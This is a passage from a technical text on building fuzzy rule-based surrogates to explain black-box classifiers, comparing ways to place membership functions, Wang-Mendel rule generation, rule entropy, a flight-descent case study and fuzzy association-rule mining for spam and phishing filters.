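An expert can name the labels and give a typical value for each. This is the best way to give a label its everyday meaning, and it lets peaks fall on values that are already special, such as the freezing point of water or normal body temperature. But the expert has to spend time on every feature, and the model's predictions may change at values quite different from the ones the expert chose.

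Equal widths need only the lowest and highest values in the data. For glucose readings from 60 to 200 and three labels, each third of the range is about 47 wide, and the labels peak at 83, 130 and 177, the middles of the thirds. Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a few evenly distributed fuzzy sets are easier to understand. But a single extreme reading stretches every label. If one patient has a reading of 400, the peaks move to 117, 230 and 343, and almost every reading is labelled "low" or "medium".

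Percentiles avoid this. With $K$ labels, Tekin starts from peaks at

$$c_k = Q\!\left(\frac{k-0.5}{K}\right), \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $Q$ gives the value below which that share of the data lies. Three labels have their peaks at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles, so each covers a similar number of cases. "High" then means high for this group of patients, and in a diabetes clinic it would start at a higher reading than in a school. Percentiles also fail on columns with many repeated values. If two thirds of the entries are zero, "low" and "medium" both peak at zero.

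*Interpretable Diagnostics with SHAP-Rule* (Khalyasmaa, Matrenin and Eroshenko, 2025) uses up to seven labels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Its procedure has four steps.

1. Transform each value with the inverse hyperbolic sine, $\operatorname{arcsinh}(x) = \ln\bigl(x + \sqrt{x^2+1}\bigr)$. It compresses large values much as a logarithm does but also accepts zero and negative numbers.
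2. Find the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum of the transformed values. Add two Tukey fences, which lie 1.5 times the distance between the outer quartiles beyond those quartiles and conventionally mark where outliers begin. A fence that would fall outside the data moves in to the minimum or maximum.
3. Convert the seven points back to the original scale and use them as the peaks of triangles. The median is the peak of "average".
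4. Working outwards from the median, drop labels whose points coincide.

Suppose the glucose readings have quartiles of 90, 110 and 140, a minimum of 60 and a maximum of 200. Both fences fall outside the data, so the two "extremely" labels disappear and five remain, with "high" peaking at 200. If one patient with a reading of 400 is added, "high" peaks at the upper fence, about 272, and "extremely high" peaks at 400. The labels from "low" to "above average" keep their peaks, but a reading of 200, which was fully "high" before, is now "high" to degree 0.46 and "above average" to degree 0.54.

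The transformation changes little except the fences. It preserves the order of the values, so the quartiles are essentially the same once converted back to the original scale. Without the transformation, the upper fence would be 215. It also barely changes values well below 1, so a change of units can change the labels.

Clustering methods look for groups in the values. K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns each value to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. If the centres become the peaks of triangular membership functions, neighbouring functions cross where the clusters meet.

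A Gaussian mixture instead fits $K$ bell curves to the values, each with its own mean $m_k$, spread $\sigma_k$ and weight $\pi_k$. The degree of membership is the share of the total height that belongs to one curve:

$$\mu_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, N(x; m_k, \sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, N(x; m_j, \sigma_j)}$$

These degrees always add up to 1. Unlike Zadeh's degrees, each is the probability that the value came from that curve. But the labels may not be meaningful. Suppose "low" is a narrow curve with mean 100 and spread 8, and "high" is a wide one with mean 130, spread 30 and the same weight. A reading of 100 is "low" to degree 0.86, and a reading of 130 is almost fully "high". But a reading of 60 is also almost fully "high", because the narrow curve is almost zero that far from its mean. This breaks both convexity and order, so anyone who uses mixtures should plot the resulting curves before naming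 them.

### Labels from the model's predictions

None of these methods takes account of where the model's predictions change. Tekin does so by fitting a small decision tree for each feature, which predicts the black-box model's output from that feature alone. A tree with $K$ leaves has $K-1$ cuts, each placed to separate the predicted classes as well as possible. Every leaf must hold at least 2% of the cases. The cuts divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals, and the middle of each interval becomes a peak. Tekin uses this method only for classifiers and keeps percentiles for models with numeric outputs.

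Suppose the readings run from 60 to 200 and the tree cuts at 100 and 140. The midpoints of the three intervals are 80, 120 and 170. "Low" and "medium" cross halfway between their midpoints, at 100, which matches the first cut. But "medium" and "high" cross at 145, when they should cross at the second cut, 140. A patient with a reading of 142 is therefore above the model's cut, yet is "medium" to degree 0.56 and "high" to degree 0.44.

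In general, the crossing point misses the cut by a quarter of the difference between the widths of the two adjacent intervals:

$$\text{crossing} - \text{cut} = \frac{\text{width above} - \text{width below}}{4}$$

If each word's membership peaks at the midpoint of its interval, adjacent words cross at the tree's cut only if their intervals are equally wide. Otherwise the crossing point shifts toward the wider interval by a quarter of the difference in width. Here that shift is (60 − 40)/4 = 5, which puts the crossing point at 145 instead of 140. The outermost intervals extend to the lowest and highest values in the data, so one reading of 400 would move the crossing point from 145 to 195, even if the tree still cut at 140.

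In this example, moving the last peak from 170 to 160 solves the problem. But Mencar, Lucarelli and colleagues (2013) prove in *Design of Strong Fuzzy Partitions from Cuts* that suitable triangles don't always exist. Two neighbouring peaks must be equally far from the cut between them. If the cuts are at 100, 110, 150 and 160, the second label's peak lies between 100 and 110, so the third label's peak must be less than 10 above 110. The fourth label's peak lies between 150 and 160, so the third label's peak must also be less than 10 below 150, and no point meets both conditions.

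Trapezoids, which have a flat top instead of a peak, can match any set of cuts. In one of Mencar and colleagues' procedures, each slope is centred on its cut and extends on both sides by half the width of the narrower adjacent interval. For cuts at 100 and 140, "low" gives way to "medium" between 80 and 120, and "medium" to "high" between 120 and 160. The table compares this procedure with the other methods and assumes that the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles are 82, 110 and 156.

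| Method | "Medium" meets "high" | With one added reading of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 153 | 287 |
| Percentiles | 133 | about 133 |
| Midpoints between cuts | 145 | 195 |
| Trapezoids centred on cuts | 140 | 140 |

Mencar and colleagues tested their procedures on five synthetic data sets with two features and three classes. Trapezoids whose slopes depend on the interval widths had an average classification error of 7.8%, against 17.0% for triangles. Much of the gap comes from one data set, on which triangles misclassified 44% of cases. Trapezoids that all had the same steep slope did worse than triangles on three of the five data sets, so matching the cuts is not enough by itself to beat triangles. These errors are measured against the true classes, and nobody seems to have tested whether trapezoids would improve the fidelity of rules like Tekin's.

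Castiello and Mencar (2020), in *Fine-tuning the fuzziness of strong fuzzy partitions through PSO*, found that the slopes had little influence when the strongest rule decided alone, and more when the rules' votes were added. When the strongest rule decides alone, the result depends mostly on the crossing points.

### How much the choice of partition matters

Tekin compared four ways of placing three labels per feature, using a random forest as the black-box model and keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The figures are fidelities on held-out cases.

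| Data set | Percentiles | Equal widths | K-means | Tree-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.956 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| German Credit | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| Heart Disease | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.892 |
| Magic Gamma | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.856 | 0.829 |
| Mean | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.893 |

Tree-based cuts have the highest mean fidelity, but their advantage is smaller than Tekin's comparison suggests. Tekin reports a gain of 2.5 percentage points over percentiles, described as the strongest alternative, but k-means is stronger and only 0.7 points behind tree-based cuts. That lead depends entirely on Adult Income, since k-means has a slightly higher mean on the other four data sets. Fidelity on a single data set also varied between random seeds, with an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points. K-means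 does surprisingly well for a method that ignores the model. Tekin suggests that it suits features whose values fall into separate groups, as several do in Magic Gamma, a set of telescope measurements.

The number of labels makes a similar difference. Tekin tried two to five on the same data sets:

| Labels per feature | Mean fidelity | Possible combinations with seven features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.870 | 128 |
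| 3 | 0.893 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 0.898 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 78,125 |

Tekin keeps three labels as a compromise between fidelity and interpretability, because five labels make the grid of possible combinations much larger. With five labels on seven features, there are more possible combinations than cases in Adult Income, the largest of the data sets (48,842 cases). A reader would also have to distinguish five words per feature for a gain of less than two points of fidelity. Tekin's other reason, that the gains in fidelity level off beyond three labels, is weaker, because going from four to five labels adds more (1.2 points) than going from three to four (0.5 points).

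### Why one-feature cuts fail on XOR

Cutting each feature separately can miss a pattern that depends on two features together. In the XOR test, the class is 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise (XOR with the classes swapped). The random forest learned this pattern with an accuracy of 0.987, but Tekin's rules reached a fidelity of only 0.736. Tree surrogates, which are ordinary decision trees fitted to the forest's predictions, averaged 0.839, although one fell to 0.540.

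Here, half of the cases at every value of $x_1$ are in class 1 and half are in class 0, so no cut on $x_1$ separates the classes. The cuts of a tree trained on $x_1$ alone therefore depend on chance variation in the sample.

Fuzzy rules themselves can represent this pattern exactly. Give each feature two labels, "negative" and "positive", that cross at zero, and write one rule for each of the four combinations. Let $u$ and $v$ be the degrees to which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are "positive". With the product as "and", the difference between the votes for class 1 and class 0 is

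$$uv + (1-u)(1-v) - u(1-v) - (1-u)v = (2u-1)(2v-1)$$

This is above zero exactly when both features are on the same side of zero, so the rules are always right if the labels cross at zero. But if the labels cross at 0.3 and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each feature falls on the wrong side of its crossing point 15% of the time. The rules are wrong when this happens to exactly one feature, so their fidelity drops to 0.745, close to what Tekin measured.

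Badly placed cuts may not fully explain the result. Tekin's method is based on Wang-Mendel, a 1992 procedure for building rules from data. The plain Wang-Mendel method does not use trees to place its labels, yet it reached only 0.752 on the XOR test. Elsewhere, Tekin runs it with two labels placed at percentiles, which should cross very near zero on symmetric data. If the XOR test used the same settings and included other columns, the feature ranking could be part of the cause, because it gives each XOR feature a score of about zero.

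The failure is specific to interactions of this kind. When the boundary between the classes was a slanted straight line, the rules' fidelity stayed within about six points of the forest's accuracy. An analyst who suspects an interaction can try two labels that cross at the median, or take the cuts from a tree fitted to several features at once.

### Importance scores in place of membership functions

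Klimo and Králik (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier*, replace membership functions with importance scores. They worked with a small image-recognition network, whose early layers turn each picture into a list of features. For each picture, they compute every feature's importance $y_i$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{y_i - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

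They treat each score as how true it is that the feature must be present for the decision. A score below 1/3 means that the feature must be absent, and they ignore features with scores between 1/3 and 2/3 as irrelevant. The pattern of present, absent and irrelevant features works like the "if" part of a rule. A new picture gets the class of the best-matching pattern from training, and each pattern matches only as well as its weakest condition.

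The patterns agreed with the network on every test picture of handwritten digits and clothing when the importance scores came from DeconvNet, a method that traces importance backwards through the network. Using the rescaled feature values instead of importance scores lowered agreement to 99.2% for digits and 91.8% for clothing.

Perfect agreement is less impressive if the importance scores already carry information about the answer that the rules are supposed to reproduce. They do when a method such as DeconvNet computes importance with respect to the network's output for the winning class. The scores also depend on the whole picture, so the same feature value can count as "present" in one picture and "irrelevant" in another. A label like "high glucose" would be useless if its meaning changed from patient to patient. The features are also internal quantities of the network, which Klimo and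 Králik acknowledge need their own explanation.

### Whether "high" keeps its unit

A label that satisfies every formal condition can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what the feature measures. Spambase, the collection of emails behind the spam filter in the previous section, has a column for the frequency of the word "george". A Gaussian mixture with three labels makes values up to 2.2 "low", values from 2.2 to 12.6 "medium" and values above 13.4 "high". "Medium" and "high" overlap only between 12.6 and 13.4, less than one unit in a range of 33, so these labels are barely fuzzy.

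*SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the documentation by the people who compiled the data, defines the George column as a percentage: 100 times the number of occurrences of the word, divided by the number of words in the email. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) page gives the same definition. "High" therefore means 14% or more of the words, not 14 or more mentions, and it picks out short emails that name George rather than emails that mention him often. A seven-word email that mentions him once scores 14.3 and is fully "high", while a 500-word email that mentions him ten times scores 2 and is "low".

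The same mistake affects the column for "hp". Rounded to whole numbers, its labels become "low" for 0 and "medium" for 1 to 7. But a single "hp" in an email of more than 100 words gives a value between 0 and 1, which has no label. Conditions on characters have the same problem. "Dollar signs at most 0.05" allows one dollar sign in every 2,000 characters, though a reader might take it to mean none.

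Fidelity scores cannot detect these errors, because the program computes the rules' predictions from the percentages, regardless of how the reader interprets the labels. The simplest safeguard is to print the crossing point and unit beside each label, as in "high (above about 13% of words)".

Some columns hold categories, so they have no unit to keep. One of Tekin's rules for heart disease has the antecedent "chest pain type is high", which Tekin presents as immediately interpretable to an expert. The data set stores chest pain type as a number, and in the usual coding the highest number stands for patients with no symptoms. A doctor would probably take the rule to mean severe pain. Columns like this should use the category names as labels.

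## Generating rules from the model's predictions

Once the features are chosen and the labels placed, the possible "if" parts form a grid with one cell for each combination of labels. The analyst then uses the black-box model's predictions for a set of cases to decide which cells get a rule and what each rule predicts.

### One candidate rule per case

*Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples* (Wang and Mendel, 1992) presented a five-step method that Tekin and others have since adapted.

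1. Divide each input, and the output, into labels.
2. Turn each example into a candidate rule by taking the best-fitting label on every variable.
3. Give each candidate a rule degree, the product of the example's degrees of membership in those labels.
4. Where several candidates have the same "if" part, keep the one with the highest rule degree. Add any rules that human experts have supplied.
5. Combine the rules into one output by defuzzification.

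Wang and Mendel worked with examples that paired inputs with correct outputs. To build a surrogate, the analyst replaces those outputs with the black-box model's predictions. If the output is a class, its degree is 1.

The table shows three invented patients. As in the earlier examples, the glucose labels peak at 80, 120 and 160, and the body-mass index labels peak at 20, 28 and 36.

| Patient | Glucose | Body-mass index | Model predicts | Rule degree |
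|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 (medium, 0.75) | 34 (high, 0.75) | yes | 0.56 |
| B | 118 (medium, 0.95) | 35 (high, 0.875) | no | 0.83 |
| C | 112 (medium, 0.8) | 33 (high, 0.625) | yes | 0.50 |

All three candidate rules begin "if glucose is medium and body-mass index is high". Patient B's rule has the highest degree, so the final rule predicts "no", although the model predicts "yes" for the other two patients.

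With measured data, a single recording error near the peaks could decide a rule in this way. A black-box model's predictions contain no such errors, because they are what the rules should reproduce. But patients in the same cell can get different predictions, because the model uses a feature that the rules leave out, such as age, or because its predictions change within the cell.

Wang and Mendel proved that their method can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. This result holds only with enough labels, so it doesn't guarantee a close approximation with three labels per feature.

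Later versions settle conflicts differently. *On fine-tuning of Autoencoders for Fuzzy rule classifiers* (2021) still turns each example into a rule, but computes a score for each competing class and keeps the class with the highest score. Wang (2018), in *Fast Training Algorithms for Deep Convolutional Fuzzy Systems*, takes an average over all the examples whose best-fitting labels match the cell:

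$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the output for example $i$, and $w_i$ is the product of that example's degrees of membership in the cell's labels. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the weighted average for the three patients is 0.56, which is closer to "yes".

Cells without examples have no rule. *The WM method completed* (Wang, 2003) extended the rules to the whole grid. In the 2018 version, an empty cell takes the average output of its filled neighbours, the cells one step away on a single feature, and the process repeats until every cell has a value. In a surrogate, a rule made this way is a guess about what the model would predict. The analyst can instead make up a patient whose values lie at the peaks of the cell's labels, copy the remaining features from a real patient, and run the model. As with permutation importance, the drawback is that some of these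 patients could hardly exist.

### Every case in every cell

A patient's glucose reading can be "medium" to degree 0.75 and "high" to degree 0.25, but the 1992 Wang-Mendel method uses only "medium", the label with the higher degree. Nozaki, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1996) describe a grid classifier in which each case counts towards every cell it partly belongs to. Tekin's modified Wang-Mendel method is closer to this classifier than to the original Wang-Mendel method, but it learns from a black-box model's predictions.

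Let a cell $s$ consist of one label $s_j$ on each of the $k$ selected features. The degree to which case $i$ belongs to the cell is the product of its degrees on the separate features, and the cell's support is the sum over all cases:

$$\mu_s(x_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \mu_{j,s_j}(x_{ij}), \qquad \mathrm{Supp}(s) = \sum_i \mu_s(x_i)$$

The rule for the cell predicts the class with the largest total membership, where $\hat y_i$ is the black-box model's prediction for case $i$:

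$$c(s) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = c} \mu_s(x_i)$$

The rule's confidence, $\mathrm{Conf}(s)$, is as before that class's share of the support.

In the medium-high cell, patients A and C contribute 1.06 to "yes" and patient B contributes 0.83 to "no". The rule therefore predicts "yes", with a confidence of 0.56. The three patients also give some support to five other cells. For example, patient A belongs to the cell "glucose high, body-mass index medium" to degree 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The rule for that cell has a confidence of 1, even though its total support is only 0.0625.

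Tekin discards rules whose support is below the equivalent of two full cases, or below 0.05% of the cases if there are more than 4,000. A second filter discards classification rules with a confidence below 0.5, but it never removes any when there are two classes, because the winning class always has at least half of the total. Eleven of Tekin's twelve classification data sets have two classes, which explains why confidence thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all gave the same average fidelity of 0.893 on the five data sets used to test the settings.

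The method ranks the remaining rules by confidence times support and keeps at most 729, a limit that only matters when there are seven features. It then prunes the rules to make them shorter.

A new case gets its class from the vote with squared confidence introduced in the first section:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{r:\,c_r = c} \mu_r(x)\,\mathrm{Conf}(r)^2$$

If no rule fires, the prediction is the most common class in the training data. This happened for fewer than 0.04% of test cases. Regions where no rule fires are more common when the grid is fine and there are few cases. In a small example with two features, Nozaki and colleagues found that two or three labels per feature were too coarse to classify all the training cases correctly, while six or seven left such regions.

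Nozaki and colleagues weight each rule differently, by its grade of certainty. With two classes, this is the winning class's lead over the other class, divided by the total for both. A rule with a confidence of 0.9 has almost the same weight in both systems, 0.80 in theirs and 0.81 in Tekin's. At a confidence of 0.56, the weights are 0.12 and 0.31, so rules whose class barely won the cell count for more in Tekin's vote.

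Weights also move the point at which the prediction changes. Suppose there are only two rules, "if glucose is medium then no" with a confidence of 0.9 and "if glucose is high then yes" with a confidence of 0.6. The labels cross at 140. But with weights of 0.81 and 0.36, the prediction changes where

$$0.81 \cdot \frac{160-x}{40} = 0.36 \cdot \frac{x-120}{40}$$

which is at about 148. An analyst who has carefully placed the crossing point where the model's predictions change can lose that match at the voting stage. Nozaki and colleagues turn the effect to advantage by adjusting the weights after the rules are in place. Each time a rule classifies a training case correctly, its weight rises a little, and each time it makes a mistake, its weight falls. This moves the boundaries without changing the meaning of any word.

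### Where the improvement comes from

Tekin compared the full method with a baseline meant to reproduce the 1992 original. The baseline had two labels per feature, placed at percentiles, and used the minimum as "and". The table gives the fidelity of each to a random forest, along with that of a third version, which is the full method with the minimum in place of the product.

| Data set | Baseline | Full method | Full method with minimum |
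|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.910 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.415 | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| German Credit | 0.836 | 0.851 | 0.842 |
| Heart Disease | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Magic Gamma | 0.717 | 0.829 | 0.809 |
| Mean | 0.736 | 0.893 | 0.857 |

The mean rose by 15.7 percentage points. When Tekin added the components one at a time, replacing the minimum with the product contributed 11.3 points. A third label and tree-based label placement contributed 2.1 points each.

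Breast Cancer accounts for most of the mean gain in fidelity. Its gain of 54.3 points adds 10.9 points to the mean of the five data sets, and the other four together add 4.8. Across those four, mean fidelity rises from 0.817 to 0.877, a gain of 6.0 points. Tekin acknowledges the outlier but gives the gain without it as 10.4 points, which does not match the figures for the individual data sets.

On Breast Cancer, which has two classes, the baseline scores worse than random guessing. Tekin attributes this to the combination of two labels and the minimum, which supposedly makes the products of the membership degrees nearly zero. This can't be right as stated, because the minimum of several degrees is never smaller than their product, so the cause remains unclear.

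The product looks less important when the other components are already in place. Replacing it with the minimum in the full method lowers fidelity on all five data sets, by a mean of 3.6 points, or 1.7 points without Breast Cancer. Nozaki and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which the product classified better. But the baseline may not match the original 1992 method. R Documentation's *WM model building*, the manual page for a software version of that method, and *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms* both describe rule degrees as products. Part of the 11.3 points may therefore come from replacing a minimum that Wang and Mendel did not use.

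### When the rules disagree

Several rules usually fire for the same case, and they may predict different classes. Tekin measures their disagreement by rule entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log_2 p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the share of the total firing strength that comes from rules predicting class $c$. Rule entropy is 0 if all the rules that fire predict the same class. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 1 when the firing strength is evenly split. For the two patients in the first section's voting example, the firing strengths were split 0.8125 to 0.1875 and 0.64 to 0.36, which gives rule entropies of 0.70 and 0.94.

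Many classifiers also produce a probability for each class, and the entropy of these probabilities is a common measure of the model's uncertainty. Across the twelve classification data sets, the rank correlation between this entropy and rule entropy averaged 0.420, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.115 for a set of credit card defaults and practically zero for Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar measurements with 34 features.

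A moderate correlation between rule entropy and the entropy of the model's probabilities can be expected, because rule entropy depends on how far the labels overlap. Suppose a model's probability of diabetes jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at a glucose reading of 140, and the rules are "if medium then no" and "if high then yes". At a reading of 130, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95, so the entropy of its probabilities is 0.29. But the reading is "high" to degree 0.25, so rule entropy is 0.81. Rule entropy can also be lower than the model's entropy if the model's probabilities are close to 0.5 for readings that belong fully to one label.

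Rule entropy was worse than the entropy of the model's own probabilities at detecting the model's mistakes. Tekin scored both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction (0.5 is no better than guessing). Rule entropy averaged 0.586, against 0.766 for probability entropy.

A second test looks more favourable. Tekin flagged the cases whose rule entropy was above the median for their data set. The flagged cases included 73% of the model's mistakes on average, and mistakes were 2.9 times as common among them as among all cases. This ratio could not exceed 2 if exactly half of the cases were flagged, but on many data sets more than half appear to tie at the lowest entropy, which leaves fewer to flag. The model was still right on about two thirds of the flagged cases. These results are hard to compare with the AUC scores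 because the model's errors differ between the two tests. On the Wine data set, for example, it makes no errors in one test and misclassifies 1.7% of cases in the other.

Analysts who have the model's probabilities should therefore use them to find doubtful predictions. They can also use rule entropy to explain the doubt, by looking up which rules disagree.

Tekin illustrates this with a 22-year-old defendant from the COMPAS records who has five prior offences. Three rules fire, and all predict that the defendant will reoffend, so rule entropy is 0. Tekin concludes that the model is "internally consistent on this case", but this result shows only that the rules agree. The example also seems to be made up, because the rule "if age is low and priors are high" fires at 0.82 while "if priors are high" fires at 0.78, and adding a condition can never make a rule fire more strongly.

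### Fourteen rules for landing aircraft

*A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole process, from a SHAP ranking to a printed list of rules, for a case small enough to check by hand. Its method, FEXAI, concerns continuous descent, in which an aircraft comes down smoothly with its engines near idle instead of levelling off. This saves fuel and reduces noise.

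The study used data on 1,094 flights into Doha between February and September 2024. Each flight had 29 features, 11 describing its path and 18 the weather. The study divided each arrival into segments and calculated the share that met the standard for continuous descent. Flights below 30% were labelled "Low" and the rest "Not Low". CatBoost, a method for building boosted tree ensembles, classified 92.2% of flights correctly using all 29 features. SHAP then ranked three features well above the others: the average descent rate, the number of segments, and the average change in heading between segments.

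Noroozi and colleagues gave each of these features three labels, based on expert knowledge and on plots of the SHAP values. Each training flight then produced one rule from its best-fitting labels, as in the Wang-Mendel method. At prediction, Wang and Mendel let neighbouring rules fire to different degrees, whereas FEXAI again takes only the best-fitting label on each feature and looks up the matching rule.

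This turns the fuzzy sets into ordinary intervals. If "medium" and "high" glucose cross at 140, for example, a reading of 141 has the same effect as one of 199. Only the crossing points matter, and Noroozi and colleagues list them themselves:

| Feature | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | low: below 0.026 | medium: 0.026 to 0.044 | high: above 0.044 |
| Segments | few: below 238 | moderate: 238 to 767 | many: above 767 |
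| Change in heading | straight: below 1.375° | moderate: 1.375° to 2.125° | complex: above 2.125° |

Three labels on three features make 27 cells, and the published list has 14 rules. Arranged as a grid, they look like this:

| Segments | Descent rate | Straight | Moderate heading change | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | low | Low | Not Low | Not Low |
| few | medium | Not Low | Not Low | Not Low |
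| few | high | Not Low | Not Low | Not Low |
| moderate | low | Low | Low | Low |
| many | low | Low | no rule | Low |
| moderate or many | medium or high | no rule | no rule | no rule |

The last row stands for 12 cells, so 13 cells have no rule. The 14 rules reduce to a single condition. A flight is "Not Low" if it has fewer than 238 segments and either a descent rate above 0.026 or an average heading change above 1.375°; otherwise it is "Low". The other three crossing points (0.044, 767 and 2.125°) never affect a prediction, which someone reading the 14 rules one by one could easily miss.

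"Otherwise Low" is an extrapolation for the empty cells. No rule covers a flight with a moderate number of segments and a medium descent rate, and Noroozi and colleagues do not explain what the classifier predicts for one. They also do not explain how it settles conflicts, where flights in the same cell belong to different classes. Conflicts must have occurred, because all flights in a cell get the same prediction and the classifier got about 104 of the 1,094 flights wrong. Noroozi and colleagues mention an output between 0 and 1 with a threshold of, for example, 0.5. This would amount to a majority vote if the output were the share of a cell's training flights that are "Not Low", but they do not define it that way. The final list combines the rules from five rounds of cross-validation, which could have put contradictory rules in the same cell, but none of the 14 rules contradict each other.

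Two terms in the rules also seem to be misdefined. Noroozi and colleagues define the descent rate in feet per nautical mile, which would make any rate above about half an inch per nautical mile "high". The values make sense as feet of descent per foot flown, since a typical three-degree descent is then about 0.052. The paper defines a segment as the stretch between two waypoints, but an arrival route of 20 to 50 nautical miles does not have hundreds of waypoints. The segments are more likely the intervals between recorded positions, in which case "few segments" may partly mean a short time in the area.

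The number of segments is also part of what the rules predict, because it is the denominator of the share that defines "Low". A flight with 60 compliant segments scores 30% if it has 200 segments and 15% if it has 400. Some of the link between few segments and "Not Low" may therefore come from the definition rather than from how aircraft fly. The rules could mislead a controller who reads them as advice on achieving a continuous descent.

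The simple rules lose little accuracy. FEXAI classified 90.5% of flights correctly, against 90.8% for CatBoost with the same three features, a difference of about three flights. Cutting the features from 29 to three lowered CatBoost's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, so most of FEXAI's 1.7-point shortfall against the full model comes from dropping features rather than from replacing numbers with words. FEXAI's accuracy may be slightly overstated, since Noroozi and colleagues used SHAP patterns from the same flights to design the labels.

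However, these accuracies don't measure how often FEXAI's rules agree with CatBoost. Noroozi and colleagues write that the rules "encapsulate the model's decision-making logic", but the rules are a second classifier, built from the classes recorded for the training flights, and CatBoost only supplies the SHAP values. Nobody compared the two classifiers' predictions. FEXAI is wrong on 9.5% of flights and the full CatBoost model on 7.8%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 1.7% of flights (about 19), if CatBoost's mistakes are all among FEXAI's, to 17.3% (about 189), if they never make the same mistake.

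To turn FEXAI into a surrogate for CatBoost, one would only need to replace the recorded classes of the training flights with CatBoost's predictions for them. The new rules might be the same 14. Their agreement with CatBoost on held-out flights would show how much of the model's behavior the rules capture.

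## Mining rules and cutting their number

Grid methods start with long rules because each cell specifies a label for every selected feature. Fuzzy association-rule mining starts with single conditions and adds more only while enough cases still match. It adapts a technique for finding products that shoppers often buy together. It usually finds far more rules than anyone would want to read, so a second step is needed to select which ones to keep.

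### How the search works

Mining treats each case as a shopping basket that holds the case's labels and its class. Let $\mu_A(x_i)$ be the degree to which case $i$ satisfies all the antecedents $A$, here the minimum of the separate degrees. For the rule "if $A$ then $c$" and $N$ cases,

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in c} \mu_A(x_i)$$

where $i \in c$ means that the sum runs over the cases in class $c$. Confidence is the same ratio as before. Support is stricter than in Tekin's method, because it counts only cases of the rule's own class. For the three patients in the previous section, the rule "if glucose is medium and body-mass index is high, then yes" has degrees of 0.75, 0.875 and 0.625. The first and third patients are "yes" cases, so support is 1.375/3 = 0.46 and confidence is 1.375/2.25 = 0.61. With the product in place of the minimum, confidence was 0.56, so a threshold of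 0.6 would keep the rule in one version and discard it in the other.

The Apriori algorithm, which dates from 1994, finds the rules in four steps.

1. Compute the support of every single label and discard those below a minimum.
2. Combine the surviving labels into pairs and discard the pairs below the minimum.
3. Do the same for triples, and stop there if rules may have at most three antecedents.
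4. Attach a class to each surviving combination and keep the rules whose support and confidence are high enough.

Combinations of conditions with too little support can safely be discarded early, because adding a condition can never raise support. If too few patients have both low glucose and a high body-mass index, there is no need to check longer combinations that contain both conditions.

The selection step sorts the rules by confidence and breaks ties by support. It takes the first rule, removes the cases it covers, and moves down the list, keeping only rules that cover some of the remaining cases. It stops when it runs out of cases or rules.

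### Rules for two filters

For the spam filter and the phishing detector from the section on choosing features, the search used 20 features per network, a minimum support of 0.001 and at most three antecedents. In the table, the spam rules use the features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and the phishing rules use those with the highest SHAP values.

| Minimum confidence | Spam: rules found | Spam: rules kept | Spam: coverage | Phishing: rules found | Phishing: rules kept | Phishing: coverage |
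|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 342 | 96 | 92.4% | 113 | 56 | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 238 | 90 | 89.1% | 100 | 53 | 98.4% |
| 0.8 | 157 | 81 | 48.5% | 69 | 52 | 97.2% |
| 0.9 | 120 | 71 | 43.3% | 55 | 43 | 88.3% |
| 1 | 54 | 35 | 27.9% | 8 | 8 | 4.2% |

Coverage has an unusual meaning here. A case counts as covered if at least one rule matches its features and has the right class, even if ten other rules match it and have the wrong class. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on how many cases the rules could predict correctly, apart from a default answer for cases that no rule matches.

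Much of the spam coverage comes from low-confidence rules. Rules are selected in order of confidence, so the list of 96 consists of the list of 81 followed by 15 rules with a confidence below 0.8. Those 15 rules add 44 percentage points of coverage.

A shorter spam list, based on the features with the lowest SHAP values, has 67 rules and covers 79.7% of the emails. Its last five rules all predict "not spam", with confidences from 0.62 to 0.67. One of them applies when dollar signs and the longest run of capital letters are both low, which describes about 94% of the emails. The rule is right for 62% of those, barely better than always guessing "not spam", since 61% of the whole collection is not spam. Without these five rules, coverage drops to 53.5%. Only about half of the spam emails match a rule that predicts spam.

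Some rules put two labels on the same feature. One phishing rule, for example, requires page rank to be both low and high, which selects values where the two labels overlap. The two membership degrees add up to 1, so the smaller one, and therefore the rule's firing strength, can't exceed 0.5. Six of the 67 spam rules have this form.

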